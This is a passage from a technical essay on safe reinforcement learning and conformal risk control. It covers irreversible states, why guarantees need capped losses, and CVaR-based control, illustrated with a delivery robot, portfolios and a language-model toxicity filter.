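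Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how connected such a process is by its *diameter*, D. From any state, some policy reaches any other state in at most D steps on average. With S states and A actions, their algorithm's total regret over T rounds is at most of order D × S × √(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore goes to zero as T grows.

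The diameter D plays roughly the same role in this bound as K does for the delivery robot. It is the time that recovery takes, and the bound grows with it. If recovery takes ten times as long, the learner needs a hundred times as many rounds before the bound on its average regret falls to the same level. If the process has a destroyed state that no policy can leave, D is infinite and the bound places no limit on regret.

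Processes with a finite diameter are called *communicating*. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) notes that in a communicating process, the best achievable long-run average is the same from every state. A mistake then causes only a detour of finite length, whose effect on the long-run average vanishes. *REGAL* (2012) relaxes the condition to weakly communicating processes and replaces the diameter with a smaller quantity. Such a process may contain states that the learner leaves for good whatever it does, but it still has no traps. Recent work such as *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) still assumes that every state can be reached again.

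Theorists have a good reason to assume that errors can be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. A learner with no other information cannot tell which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result without some further assumption. Most of the field assumes that every error can be recovered from, either because the process is communicating (every state can be reached from every other) or because someone resets the learner from time to time. Other analyses compare the learner only with the best that anyone could do from its current state, so a learner in the bad state counts as a success because every action there is equally poor.

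In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. In their field, "ergodic" usually means that any state can be reached from any other, and they describe an ergodic world as one where any mistake can eventually be forgiven. Their example is a robot helicopter that is learning to fly and cannot recover from a crash on its own.

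Moldovan and Abbeel therefore restrict the learner to policies that let it return. If someone recalls the helicopter at a random moment, it must be able to get back to its starting state with at least a chosen probability, δ. Its program must also be able to identify the route. Suppose there are two equally likely maps, and the way back is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A return route exists on both maps, but the helicopter has only an even chance of taking it, so setting out is unsafe if δ is above one half. Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. They instead impose a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. Their program may explore less than it safely could, but every policy it accepts meets the original requirement, provided its beliefs about the world are sound.

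This requirement deals with irreversibility directly, but it needs a model of the world, which the average guarantee does not. It also covers only a single trip. A helicopter that makes 100 trips, each with a 99 per cent chance of return, has about a 37 per cent chance of returning from all of them.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more pessimistic result about very general learners: an *asymptotically optimal* agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any environment that a computer could simulate, the value of its behaviour approaches the best achievable from its current situation. A weaker version, which is a kind of average guarantee, requires only that the average shortfall go to zero. The result holds for both versions, even though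 both are lenient because an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal if nothing better is possible from inside it.

The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent can never stop trying any course of action. If it gave one up for good after a hundred attempts, it would be ignoring a possible world that has matched the real one so far, but in which the hundred-and-first attempt brings maximal reward forever. The agent must do well in that world too. So as long as opportunities for self-destruction keep coming up, it takes them again and again, each time with at least some fixed chance p of destruction. Its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − p) to the power n, which goes to zero as n grows.

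The agent is therefore either destroyed or runs out of opportunities to harm itself, and the paper counts the second outcome as incapacitation. That is reasonable for a versatile agent in the real world, which would have to lose much of its freedom of action before it could no longer harm itself. The paper concedes that it would be an odd description of a chess program. The theorem also assumes that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

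Few engineers would require optimality in every computable world, so the theorem doesn't imply that ordinary robots are doomed. An agent that weighs the risk of exploring against its likely benefit may stop exploring, and Cohen and colleagues call this reasonable. Their criticism of the recoverability assumption applies more widely. A method designed for one kind of random noise usually does only slightly worse on another, but a method designed for a world without traps can fail completely in a world that has them.

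### Averages over time and averages over many robots

Physics and economics use *ergodic* differently, to describe a process whose average over one long run equals its average over many parallel runs at a single moment. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between these two averages with a delivery robot. The robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route through a crowd takes 10 steps, but on each trip there is a 1 per cent chance that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps.

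Across many robots, a first trip earns an average of about 89 points on the direct route and 80 on the safe one. But a robot that always takes the direct route makes an average of 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, so its expected total never exceeds 8,910 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning.

Whether the robot example counts as non-ergodic depends on the definition. Baumann and colleagues list absorbing states among the things that break ergodicity. But they also define a weaker, asymptotic form, which requires the two averages to agree only in the long run, and prove that it holds whenever the process ends up in a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. A robot that always takes the direct route meets this condition because the destroyed state is such a group on its own. Every such robot is eventually destroyed, so both averages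 are zero in the long run. The direct route looks better only because 89 points is an average over robots that are all still working.

In *The ergodicity problem in economics*, Peters builds a much broader argument on the same distinction. He traces the habit of treating the two averages as equal to statistical physics, where it is often justified. In the abstract of a talk at Imperial College London, he argued that key problems in economics and evolutionary biology exist because researchers were tempted into using ergodic models. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) uses this argument to criticize the standard economic account of choice under risk, in which people weigh the utility of each outcome by its probability. It claims that someone who follows this account is certain to lose utility over time, unless their utility function is the one that makes the process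 ergodic.

Economists have objected strongly. Doctor, Wakker and Wang replied to Peters's article in the same journal with *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020), and the Tinbergen Institute's *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020) summarizes their view that his work rests entirely on elementary errors. The delivery robot example partly supports them. The error there is calculating the expected value over a single trip. An operator who calculates the expected total over the whole run will choose the safe route without any theory of ergodicity.

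Averaging over time does not by itself protect against irreversible losses. The average guarantee already concerns one system over time, which is the perspective Peters recommends. If the designer counts destruction as a loss only in the round when it happens, the time average of the loss still goes to zero for a robot destroyed in round 1,000.

### Slow recovery and accumulating damage

Many losses lie between a near miss and destruction. Suppose a breakdown sends the delivery robot to a workshop for 50 rounds, and the designer records a full loss of 1 in each round. Standing still prevents new breakdowns, so eventual safety holds, but not with K = 50, because the mean loss over the 50 workshop rounds is 1. To bring the mean down to 0.01, the robot needs another 4,950 rounds without loss, so K is 5,000. K is the repair time divided by the target, so a target of 0.001 raises K to 50,000,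 and the theorem no longer covers a run of 10,000 rounds.

With the target at 0.01, the permitted total over 10,000 rounds rises from 111 full losses to 5,110. Most of this increase comes from the general form of the theorem. This robot can break down only while λ is above zero. The breakdown and the 50 rounds in the workshop then lower λ by at most 51 × 0.099, so it never falls below about −5.05. Putting that floor into the identity gives a permitted total of about 160. On either calculation, the slack grows in proportion to the repair time, without limit. If the robot breaks down at 1 metre per second, it also leaves the workshop with a speed limit of about −4, so it stands still for another 4,000 rounds or so.

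Damage can also build up without any breakdown. Suppose every round of driving wears away 1 per cent of the robot's remaining sensor range, and the designer records this as a loss of 0.01. With a target of 0.01, every round is exactly on target, so λ never moves. After 100 rounds the robot has 37 per cent of its original range, and after 500 it has less than 1 per cent. The target limits the rate of damage, but the safety of someone in the robot's path depends on how much range is left. The designer could instead record the missing range as the loss. A worn sensor would then cause a high loss in every later round, however cautiously the robot drove, and eventual safety would fail as it does for a destroyed robot.

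Baumann and colleagues use a coin-tossing game to study losses that compound in this way. A player starts with 100 points and stakes their whole total on every toss. Heads adds 50 per cent and tails takes away 40 per cent, so the expected total grows by 5 per cent per toss. After two tosses the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36, and only one of them leaves the player ahead. After 100 tosses the median player has about half a point, but a few enormous winners raise the expected total to about 13,000.

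Unlike in the delivery robot example, a longer period doesn't make the expected value a better guide here, because the expected total keeps growing while almost every player is ruined. Average-reward reinforcement learning, which maximizes the long-run average reward per round, has the same problem. It averages over possible outcomes before comparing policies, so it would also stake everything.

The remedies that Baumann and colleagues review, which researchers have so far tried only in simple simulated tasks, make the learner focus on growth along a single run. One remedy trains the learner on changes in a transformed total, and with a suitable transformation the learner finds a policy that wins the game. For a game in which gains and losses multiply, the natural transformation is the logarithm, because it turns a product into a sum that an average can represent. The best stake on this scale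 is a quarter of the total, which gives a typical player a gain of about 0.6 per cent per toss.

Taking logarithms also turns the product of survival chances into a sum. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a round in which destruction is certain has an infinite loss, and the theorem applies only to losses with a finite maximum.

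## What does the assumption of bounded losses leave out?

The theorem works for any bounded loss, and Lekeufack and colleagues use the range from 0 to 1 only for simplicity. The designer can choose a different maximum, the *loss cap* B, and record any larger harm as B. Dividing every loss and the target by B brings the problem back to the range from 0 to 1. In the original units, the theorem becomes

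average loss after t rounds ≤ ε + B × [(λ(1) − λsafe)/η + K]/t

where η is now the learning rate for the scaled losses. The target stays the same, but the slack is B times as large. With a low cap, the bound is tight but the recorded average leaves out most of a large harm. With a high cap, the recorded average includes the harm but the bound is loose.

### One death under two caps

Suppose that each of the delivery robot's routine errors, such as blocking someone's path, costs 1, and that killing someone costs 1,000,000.

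With a cap of 1, a blocked path and a death are each recorded as a loss of 1. With a true loss of 1,000,000, one death in 10,000 rounds adds 100 to the true average but only 0.0001 to the recorded average. If the target is 0.05, the guarantee allows a total recorded loss of 500 plus the slack over those rounds, and it holds whether the robot blocked 500 paths or killed 500 people.

The designer can count the full loss from a death by setting the cap at 1,000,000. To keep the true average loss at 0.05, the scaled target must then be 0.05/1,000,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁸. This allows one death in 20 million rounds if there are no other losses.

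A robot that starts at or above λsafe has at least one unit of slack, which adds 1/t to the scaled bound. That addition shrinks to the size of the target, 5 × 10⁻⁸, after 20 million rounds. At one round per second, this takes about 231 days without a break, and the bound is then still twice the target. After 10,000 rounds, the bound on the true average is still 100.05.

The high cap also changes how the robot behaves. With a learning rate of 0.1, a routine error now lowers the speed limit by about a ten-millionth of a metre per second, so the robot effectively ignores it. If the designer raises the learning rate to 100,000, a routine error lowers the limit by 0.095 metres per second, as it did with a cap of 1. But a death then lowers the limit by about 100,000 metres per second, and each quiet round raises it by only 0.005, so the robot stands still for the next 20 million rounds. Stopping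 for that long may be an appropriate response, but it does not prevent the death.

### How many calibration cases a high cap requires

The batch version of the method, which sets λ once from n past cases, has the same difficulty. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) gives its rule for a general cap. In the robot's notation, the rule picks the largest λ for which

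(sum of the n past losses + B)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

If the operator knew the loss on the new case, keeping the average loss over all n + 1 cases at or below ε would be enough, because the cases are exchangeable and so the new one has the same expected loss as any other. The operator doesn't know the new case's loss in advance, so the rule uses the worst possible value, B, instead.

Even if every past loss is zero, the rule requires B/(n + 1) ≤ ε, so the number of past cases, n, must be at least B/ε − 1. With a loss cap B of 1,000,000 and a target ε of 0.05, that is 19,999,999 cases.

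| Cap | Added to the recorded average by one death in 10,000 rounds | Scaled target | Rounds until one unit of slack equals the target | Fewest calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 20 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.00005 | 20,000 | 19,999 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.00000005 | 20 million | 19,999,999 |

These minimums assume no losses in the past cases. If those cases include one death, the operator needs about 40 million of them. If there are no deaths but routine errors cause an average loss of 0.04 per round, the target leaves only 0.01 for the unseen case, and the operator needs about 100 million.

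*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of loss-free cases required by letting the cap depend on λ. Suppose an engineer can show that at walking pace the robot can do no worse than bruise someone, and that a bruise counts as a loss of 100. The cap for such speeds is then 100, and 1,999 loss-free cases are enough to permit them. Permitting speeds at which the robot could kill someone still requires 20 million cases. The reduction comes from the engineer's knowledge of collisions, since past cases cannot show the worst possible outcome at a given speed.

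### Caps in published experiments

In the pedestrian experiment of Lekeufack and colleagues, the loss was the negative of the distance to the nearest person, clipped to the size of the video. The clip affects only people who are far away. The loss also cannot rise above zero, its value at contact, because a distance cannot be negative. Every collision therefore has the same loss, whether the robot brushes against someone's sleeve or knocks a child over at full speed.

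The upper limit on distance also affects how strict the target is. If the video allows distances up to 20 metres, the robot can touch someone in nine rounds out of ten and still meet the target, because one round at 20 metres brings the average to 2 metres. Clipping distances at 4 metres would let it touch someone in at most half of its rounds. A cap on the safe side of a loss limits how much good rounds can offset bad ones, so a designer who worries about catastrophes may want a tight cap.

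In the stock-trading test, the loss in each hour was the share of money that the agent's decision lost. Lekeufack and colleagues also clipped this loss, but they do not state the level. The clipping probably did not affect their results, because they drew the simulated hourly returns from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.48 per cent. Under that distribution, a loss of more than 2.4 per cent in one hour is five standard deviations from the mean and occurs about once in 2,000 years of trading. With real prices, a clip at 5 per cent would record a crash of 30 per cent as a loss of 5 per cent.

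Ye, Qiu and colleagues (2026) deal with this problem more openly in *Finite-Sample Conformal Risk Bounds for Joint Value-at-Risk and Expected-Shortfall Forecasting*. Banks that use their own risk models must hold capital according to their *expected shortfall* (another name for CVaR), the mean loss on the worst 2.5 per cent of days. The *value-at-risk* is the loss at which those worst days begin. Ye and colleagues wanted to calibrate forecasts of both, but large market losses are too extreme for a method that needs a cap on losses. They therefore control a *surrogate loss*, a bounded quantity that stands in for the one they care about.

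A day records zero if the loss stays below the predicted value-at-risk. If the loss exceeds it, the day is called a breach and records a fixed charge plus a charge for depth. Depth is measured in units of the gap between the predicted value-at-risk and the predicted expected shortfall, up to a maximum of three gaps. Suppose the forecaster predicts a value-at-risk of 2 per cent and an expected shortfall of 3 per cent, so the gap is 1 percentage point, and both charges are 1.

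| Actual loss | Depth in gaps | Recorded loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | no breach | 0 |
| 3% | 1 | 2 |
| 5% | 3 | 4 |
| 40% | 38, counted as 3 | 4 |

Their method raises both forecasts by the same amount until the expected surrogate loss meets the target. The surrogate can differ from the real tail because it is capped, which makes the last two rows equal, and because it measures losses beyond the value-at-risk in units of the forecaster's own predicted gap between value-at-risk and expected shortfall. If the predicted expected shortfall were 4 per cent, the gap would be 2 points, and the 5 per cent loss would count as 2.5 instead of 4. Ye and colleagues therefore claim a guarantee only for the surrogate. The guarantee is evidence about expected shortfall only if the predicted gap is a sound estimate of how far losses typically exceed the value-at-risk. They report that the estimate was roughly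 sound in their data, with a mild discrepancy for Bitcoin.

The paper's printed settings do not match its results, however. It lists charges of 0.025 each, so no daily value could exceed 0.10. With a breach rate of 2.51 per cent, the average could then be at most about 0.0025, but the paper reports 0.050. Charges of 1 and a typical depth of one gap would produce that figure, so the listed charges are probably wrong.

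Capping also has a practical advantage. When Ye and colleagues removed the cap, their forecast score varied nearly three times as much between training runs, because a single extreme day could dominate the calibration. A forecaster may reasonably want to limit the influence of such a day, but in a safety application the extreme day may be the main reason for measuring the loss.

### Why the cap cannot simply be dropped

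No method can provide the average guarantee without a cap on losses, because an opponent could wait until the last round and then cause a loss larger than any bound on the total.

If losses are unbounded, a finite sample cannot give a reliable upper limit on the mean loss, even when the data come from one fixed distribution and no opponent can choose the loss. This follows from a classical result in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956). Suppose a robot's true mean loss is 0.05 and an analyst has records of 10,000 independent rounds. A second robot behaves exactly like the first, except that in each round it has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of 10¹². Its mean loss is about a million. The chance that 10,000 rounds contain no such event is 0.999999 to the power of 10,000, or about 99 per cent, and the second robot's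 records would then look just like those of the first.

The analyst wants a formula that uses the records to compute an upper limit on the mean, and the limit must be correct at least 95 per cent of the time for every possible robot. The formula must therefore give the second robot a limit of about a million or more at least 95 per cent of the time. The first robot's records are almost always indistinguishable from the second's, so the formula must also give the first robot a limit that high at least 94.9 per cent of the time, even though that robot's mean is 0.05. Making the rare loss larger raises this limit without bound, and making it rarer brings the 94.9 per cent arbitrarily close to 95.

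*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) states the conclusion for losses that are never negative: an upper limit that is valid for all of them at the 95 per cent level must be infinite at least 95 per cent of the time. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the theorem to show that a confidence interval for an average outcome can be both valid for every distribution and finite in length only if the outcomes are bounded. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) notes that a valid confidence set is still possible, though not a useful one, and avoids the problem by assuming that all values lie in a known finite interval.

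The same mixture shows that a batch method also needs a cap on losses. Suppose the method sometimes chooses a speed at which the robot moves when it is given the first robot's records. It would then choose that speed almost as often for the second robot. The second robot's expected loss at that speed includes one millionth of the rare loss, which can be large enough to exceed any target. A method that is valid for every robot must therefore always choose to stand still. The formula n ≥ B/ε − 1 leads to the same conclusion, because the required number of cases grows without limit as B does.

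One could object that no real harm is infinite. There are only so many people in the square, and an insurer's losses are capped too. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) lists several such caps, including policy limits, limits in treaties between insurers, and the value of the buildings in a disaster area. It also describes a statistical test for a cap, which checks whether the few largest claims fall below the pattern that the others follow.

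This objection is right, so the theorem does not rule out a bound for a real robot. But a true cap on harm may be enormous, and the number of rounds or cases needed grows in proportion to it. The insurance test also needs claims close to the cap, but an operator hopes never to record a death. A policy limit caps only what the insurer pays, so a homeowner whose loss exceeds the limit bears the rest.

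Data on unbounded losses can still show that a system is dangerous. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) tests claims about a mean, assuming only that the values are never negative. Suppose the claim is that a robot's mean loss is at most 0.05. If that is true, the chance of a loss of 1 or more is at most 5 per cent in any round, because a higher chance would by itself push the mean above 0.05. Twenty such losses in 100 independent rounds would be strong evidence against the claim, but even a million rounds without loss would not establish it.

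### What weaker assumptions buy

The analyst can replace the cap with an assumption about how the losses vary. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* lists a known variance and a condition on the tail as the usual substitutes.

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* uses the coefficient of variation, c, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If the analyst knows an upper limit on c, an inequality proved by Pinelis and Utev gives an upper limit on the mean. That limit on the mean is finite only if the number of cases exceeds (c² + 1) × ln(1/δ), where δ is the accepted chance of error. For a 5 per cent chance of error, this threshold is about 3 × (c² + 1).

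This works well for losses that vary a lot but in a regular way. For a heavy-tailed log-normal distribution that the paper tests, c² + 1 is about 55, so 164 cases are enough to give a finite limit. For a robot whose only loss is a death in one round out of 20 million, c² + 1 is 20 million, and the analyst needs about 60 million cases. So when the danger is a rare catastrophe, replacing the cap with a known variation does not reduce the number of cases needed.

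When c is unknown, the paper suggests estimating it from the sample or trying several values. In its simulations, the limits based on an estimated c were reliable even for heavy tails. But those samples had at most 10,000 cases, and none of the distributions combined ordinary losses with a separate catastrophe so rare that a sample of that size would almost certainly miss it. An estimate of c from a sample without the catastrophe would reflect only the routine errors.

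Knowing that the variance is finite, but not its size, helps even less, because the guarantee then holds only as the number of cases approaches infinity. The paper's simulations show that the resulting limits, which rely on a normal approximation, are wrong far more often than they should be when losses have heavy tails.

Some losses have tails so heavy that their variance is infinite, but the analyst may still be able to assume a limit on a lower *moment*, the mean of the loss raised to some power. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) reports how such heavy tails slow learning. If the power is 2, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so ten times the accuracy requires 100 times the data. If it is 1.5, the error shrinks with the cube root, so the same improvement requires 1,000 times the data.

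A bound on a moment can also show how much a cap leaves out. Ye and colleagues prove that the uncapped surrogate's mean exceeds the capped one's by at most a remainder that shrinks as the cap rises. For exchange rates, they assume a bound on the moment of order 2.5, and multiplying the cap on depth by about 4.6 cuts the remainder to a tenth. Bitcoin has heavier tails, so they assume a bound only on the moment of order 1.7, and the cap must be multiplied by about 27 for the same reduction. A higher cap needs more calibration cases, so the analyst has to weigh a smaller remainder against the need for more data. Ye and colleagues chose these orders from estimates of the tails, and they say this diagnostic choice does not prove that the moments are finite.

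For a system that has never had a catastrophe, all these assumptions are about events missing from its data. Suppose someone assures the delivery robot's operator that the mean squared loss is at most 50,000. A death has a squared loss of 10¹², so its probability can be at most 50,000/10¹², or one in 20 million. The assumption about variance therefore already implies the limit on deaths that the operator wanted to establish. It is useful if engineers have independent grounds for it, such as crash tests, but it adds no information if it was inferred from the robot's own record, which has no catastrophes in it.

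Recent research on conformal risk control, the family of methods that includes the batch rule, has relaxed other conditions but kept the cap on losses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) covers losses that can both rise and fall with λ, but its version of the standard rule still reserves part of the target for a worst-case loss on the new case. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) finds that the standard rule leaves some of the permitted loss unused and constructs less cautious rules that use it, but these also assume bounded losses. Yeh and colleagues need a cap even when they control CVaR instead of the mean. Future methods might replace the cap with a weaker assumption, but the mixture argument shows that they will still need some assumption.

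### Putting a price on a death

The figure of 1,000,000 for a death was arbitrary, and someone has to choose it. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* shows how such figures can shape a system's output. In one of its examples, each possible label has its own loss if the system leaves it out of the prediction set, as in medical diagnosis. The smallest sets that meet the target include every label whose probability times loss exceeds a threshold. Suppose the loss is 1,000 for overlooking a tumour and 1 for overlooking a cyst. A tumour with a probability of 1 per cent then scores 10 and a cyst with a probability of 50 per cent scores 0.5, so the system lists the tumour first, whereas it would list the cyst first if the two losses were equal.

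The paper takes the size of each loss as given. For the delivery robot, assigning a death a loss of 1,000,000 treats it as being as bad as a million blocked paths, and over 20 million rounds a target of 0.05 allows either. An operator who thinks a death is worse than that can double its loss, but this also doubles the required rounds and calibration cases to 40 million. An operator who believes that no number of blocked paths could be as bad as a death has in effect assigned it an infinite loss, and then no finite number of cases is enough. Refusing to assign a number doesn't remove the trade-off, because anyone who lets the robot move at all accepts some chance of a death in exchange for deliveries, and the speed limit they set reflects how large a chance they accept.

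The operator can avoid comparing deaths with blocked paths by recording them separately. One loss is 1 for a routine error and 0 otherwise, and the other is 1 for a death and 0 otherwise. Each has its own target. In the batch version, the operator calculates a λ for each loss and uses the lower one. Both guarantees then hold, because neither loss rises when λ falls. Meeting the routine target takes as few as 19 loss-free cases. But the operator still has to choose an acceptable frequency of deaths. If it is one in 20 million rounds, the target for deaths is 5 × 10⁻⁸, and meeting it takes the same 20 million cases as before.

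A hard constraint forbids every action that could kill someone, so it doesn't require a loss value or a frequency for deaths. To apply it, the operator has to identify those actions, which requires a model of the robot and its surroundings as well as a record of past losses.

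## Does controlling the tail instead of the average solve the problem?

An operator without a model good enough to rule out dangerous actions can still choose a guarantee that limits the mean loss over the worst rounds instead of over all rounds.

### Value-at-risk and CVaR

Suppose the delivery robot records ten losses, listed here from smallest to largest:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 1

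The mean of the ten losses is 0.2. The *value-at-risk* at level β is the smallest number such that the loss is at or below it in at least a share β of the rounds. At β = 0.8 it is 0.2, because eight of the ten losses are 0.2 or less. The *conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, is the mean loss in the worst 1 − β share of rounds. At β = 0.8 these are the two rounds with losses of 0.4 and 1, so CVaR is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7.

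Value-at-risk ignores how bad the worst rounds are. If the last loss were 1,000 instead of 1, the value-at-risk would still be 0.2, but CVaR would be 500.2. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) also point out in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* that the value-at-risk of two risks together can exceed the sum of their separate values. Suppose each of two independent robots has a 4 per cent chance of a full loss on a given day. At β = 0.95, the value-at-risk is 0 for each robot. But the chance that at least one has a full loss is 7.84 per cent, so the value-at-risk for the pair is 1. CVaR does not have this flaw. It is 0.8 for each robot and about 1.03 for the pair.

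Rockafellar and Uryasev's main result is a formula that gives CVaR without first finding the value-at-risk:

CVaR = the minimum over c of [c + (mean of (loss − c)₊)/(1 − β)]

Here c is a trial threshold, and (loss − c)₊ is the amount by which a loss exceeds c, or zero if it does not. For the ten losses, the expression in brackets is 1.0 at c = 0, 0.7 at c = 0.2 and c = 0.4, and 1.0 at c = 1. Raising c slightly adds the same small amount in every round and subtracts 1/(1 − β) times that amount in each round whose loss is above c. These effects balance when a share 1 − β of the losses lies above c, so the minimum occurs at the value-at-risk.

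The original proof assumes that losses vary continuously. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends the theory to discrete data such as these ten losses. At β = 0.85, the worst 15% of the ten rounds is one and a half rounds, so CVaR counts all of the largest loss and half of the next one, which gives (1 + 0.2)/1.5 = 0.8.

The table compares three runs of 10,000 rounds, in which every round not mentioned has a loss of zero.

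| Losses in the run | Mean | CVaR at β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 losses of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 losses of 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| One loss of 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Unlike the mean, CVaR can distinguish a robot that constantly causes slight annoyance from one that hits 100 people. But CVaR is still an average over the worst 100 rounds. In the last row, the one collision is averaged with 99 harmless rounds, so this run has the same CVaR as the first.

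### Updating two numbers at once

The ordinary update rule cannot control CVaR directly. Its proof adds up losses round by round, but whether a loss counts towards CVaR depends on all the other losses in the run. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, solve this with the formula above, because for any fixed c the expression in brackets is an ordinary average over rounds. Their method keeps a running threshold c alongside the control variable λ. With losses between 0 and 1 and a CVaR target α, each round has four steps:

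1. The robot acts at its current λ and records its loss.
2. It computes a surrogate loss, s = c + (loss − c)₊/(1 − β).
3. It updates λ by adding η(α − s), which is the ordinary rule applied to s.
4. It updates c, using all the losses so far.

Suppose β = 0.9, α = 0.3, η = 0.1 and the threshold c is currently 0.2. The surrogate loss then counts any part of a loss above c ten times. A round with a loss of 0.2 or less has a surrogate loss of 0.2, which raises the speed limit by 0.01. A loss of 0.25 has a surrogate loss of 0.7, which lowers the limit by 0.04. A collision with a loss of 1 has a surrogate loss of 8.2, which lowers the limit by 0.79.

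The new c minimizes the total surrogate loss over all past rounds plus a penalty for moving away from 0.5, the middle of the range. The penalty prevents large jumps early in the run. It grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, while the total surrogate loss grows linearly, so the data eventually outweigh the penalty.

This can make the start of a run very cautious. With β = 0.99 and no losses, c takes 100 rounds to fall from 0.5 to 0. The surrogate loss equals c during those rounds, so it is above a target of 0.05 for most of them. At a learning rate of 0.1, a robot with an initial speed limit of 1 metre per second would stop after 26 rounds despite harming no one, and would not move again until about round 300.

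### How a regret bound gives control of CVaR

The *regret* of the thresholds is the total surrogate loss with the values of c that the method used, minus the total with the best single c chosen afterwards. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, that second total divided by T is the CVaR of the run. Therefore

CVaR of the run = average surrogate loss − regret/T

This is exact, so CVaR is close to its target if the average surrogate loss is not far above α and the regret is not far below zero. Regret can be negative because the method may change c from round to round. Chen and colleagues prove that the regret lies between −G√(T + 1)/4 and 3G√(T + 1)/4, where G is the larger of 1 and β/(1 − β).

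That leaves the average surrogate loss. Summing the updates to λ gives the same identity as before:

average surrogate loss = α + [λ(1) − λ(T+1)]/(ηT)

Again, the proof must show that λ cannot fall too far. It assumes that the loss is zero as soon as λ drops below its permitted range, which is eventual safety with K = 1. A loss of zero raises λ in the ordinary proof, but here it gives a surrogate loss of c. If c is above α, λ keeps falling even though the robot is standing still.

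The upper limit on regret prevents this. As harmless rounds accumulate, the best fixed threshold moves to zero, where those rounds add nothing to the total. The method's total can exceed the total for the best fixed threshold by at most order √T, so λ can also fall by at most order √T. Dividing by T leaves an error of order 1/√T. Reducing this error tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds, compared with ten times as many for the ordinary average guarantee, whose error is of order 1/T.

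The proof of the guarantee relies on the thresholds coming from an update with a regret bound. The paper's remark that the guarantee holds "regardless of the quality of the threshold sequence" is too strong. If the threshold c were stuck at 0.5 and the target were 0.1, every round would have a surrogate loss of at least 0.5 and λ would fall forever.

The theorem also assumes zero loss at cautious settings, which limits where it applies. The assumption holds for a chatbot that declines to answer, but not for a robot that needs several rounds to brake or is in an absorbing state such as *destroyed*.

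### Tests on share prices and toxic text

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a portfolio split between the S&P 500 index of American shares and an index of ten-year US government bonds. The control variable was the share of the money in the S&P 500, and the loss was the negative of the day's return. They set β at 0.85 and the target at 0.01, so the portfolio's mean loss on the worst 15 per cent of days should be at most about 1 per cent. A comparison portfolio kept a fixed allocation, which they tuned to control CVaR over the first 1,000 days.

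Between 1991 and 2025, the adaptive portfolio's CVaR over 180-day windows stayed close to 0.01. It rose modestly around the dot-com crash, the 2008 crisis and the turbulence from 2020 onwards, and the method moved money out of shares after each. The fixed portfolio's CVaR varied much more and rose sharply in 2008 and after the pandemic.

This is a good result for an investor who wants steady exposure to risk, but it is weaker evidence of protection against a single disaster. The worst 15 per cent of a 180-day window is 27 days, so a window with a 20 per cent loss on one day still meets the target if losses on the other 26 average less than about 0.27 per cent. The theorem also does not strictly cover this test, because a portfolio without shares holds only bonds, which can lose value too.

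In the second test, a small language model, Llama 3.2-3B, wrote several answers to each prompt. The method rejected every answer whose machine toxicity score was above λ. The loss was the highest "human" toxicity score among the remaining answers, or zero if none remained. The toxicity classifier Detoxify stood in for human raters, and a copy of it retrained on a biased set of comments produced the machine scores.

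With β = 0.85 and a target of 0.1, CVaR settled near the target in three settings. In the first, Chen and colleagues drew answers evenly from the pool. In the second, they drew more and more toxic answers as the run went on, and in the third they added random jumps to this trend. CVaR fluctuated more in the last two. A fixed threshold calibrated on 1,000 samples kept CVaR well below the target but rejected far more answers.

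The shifts followed a schedule that did not respond to λ, so the experiment did not include the kind of opponent the theorem allows for. The target is also lenient, because it permits an answer with the maximum toxicity score in 1.5 per cent of rounds, or 150 in 10,000.

### When every loss is 0 or 1

That figure comes from a simple equivalence. Suppose every loss is 0 or 1 and a share p of the rounds has a full loss. If p is at most 1 − β, all the full losses fall in the worst share, and

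CVaR = p/(1 − β)

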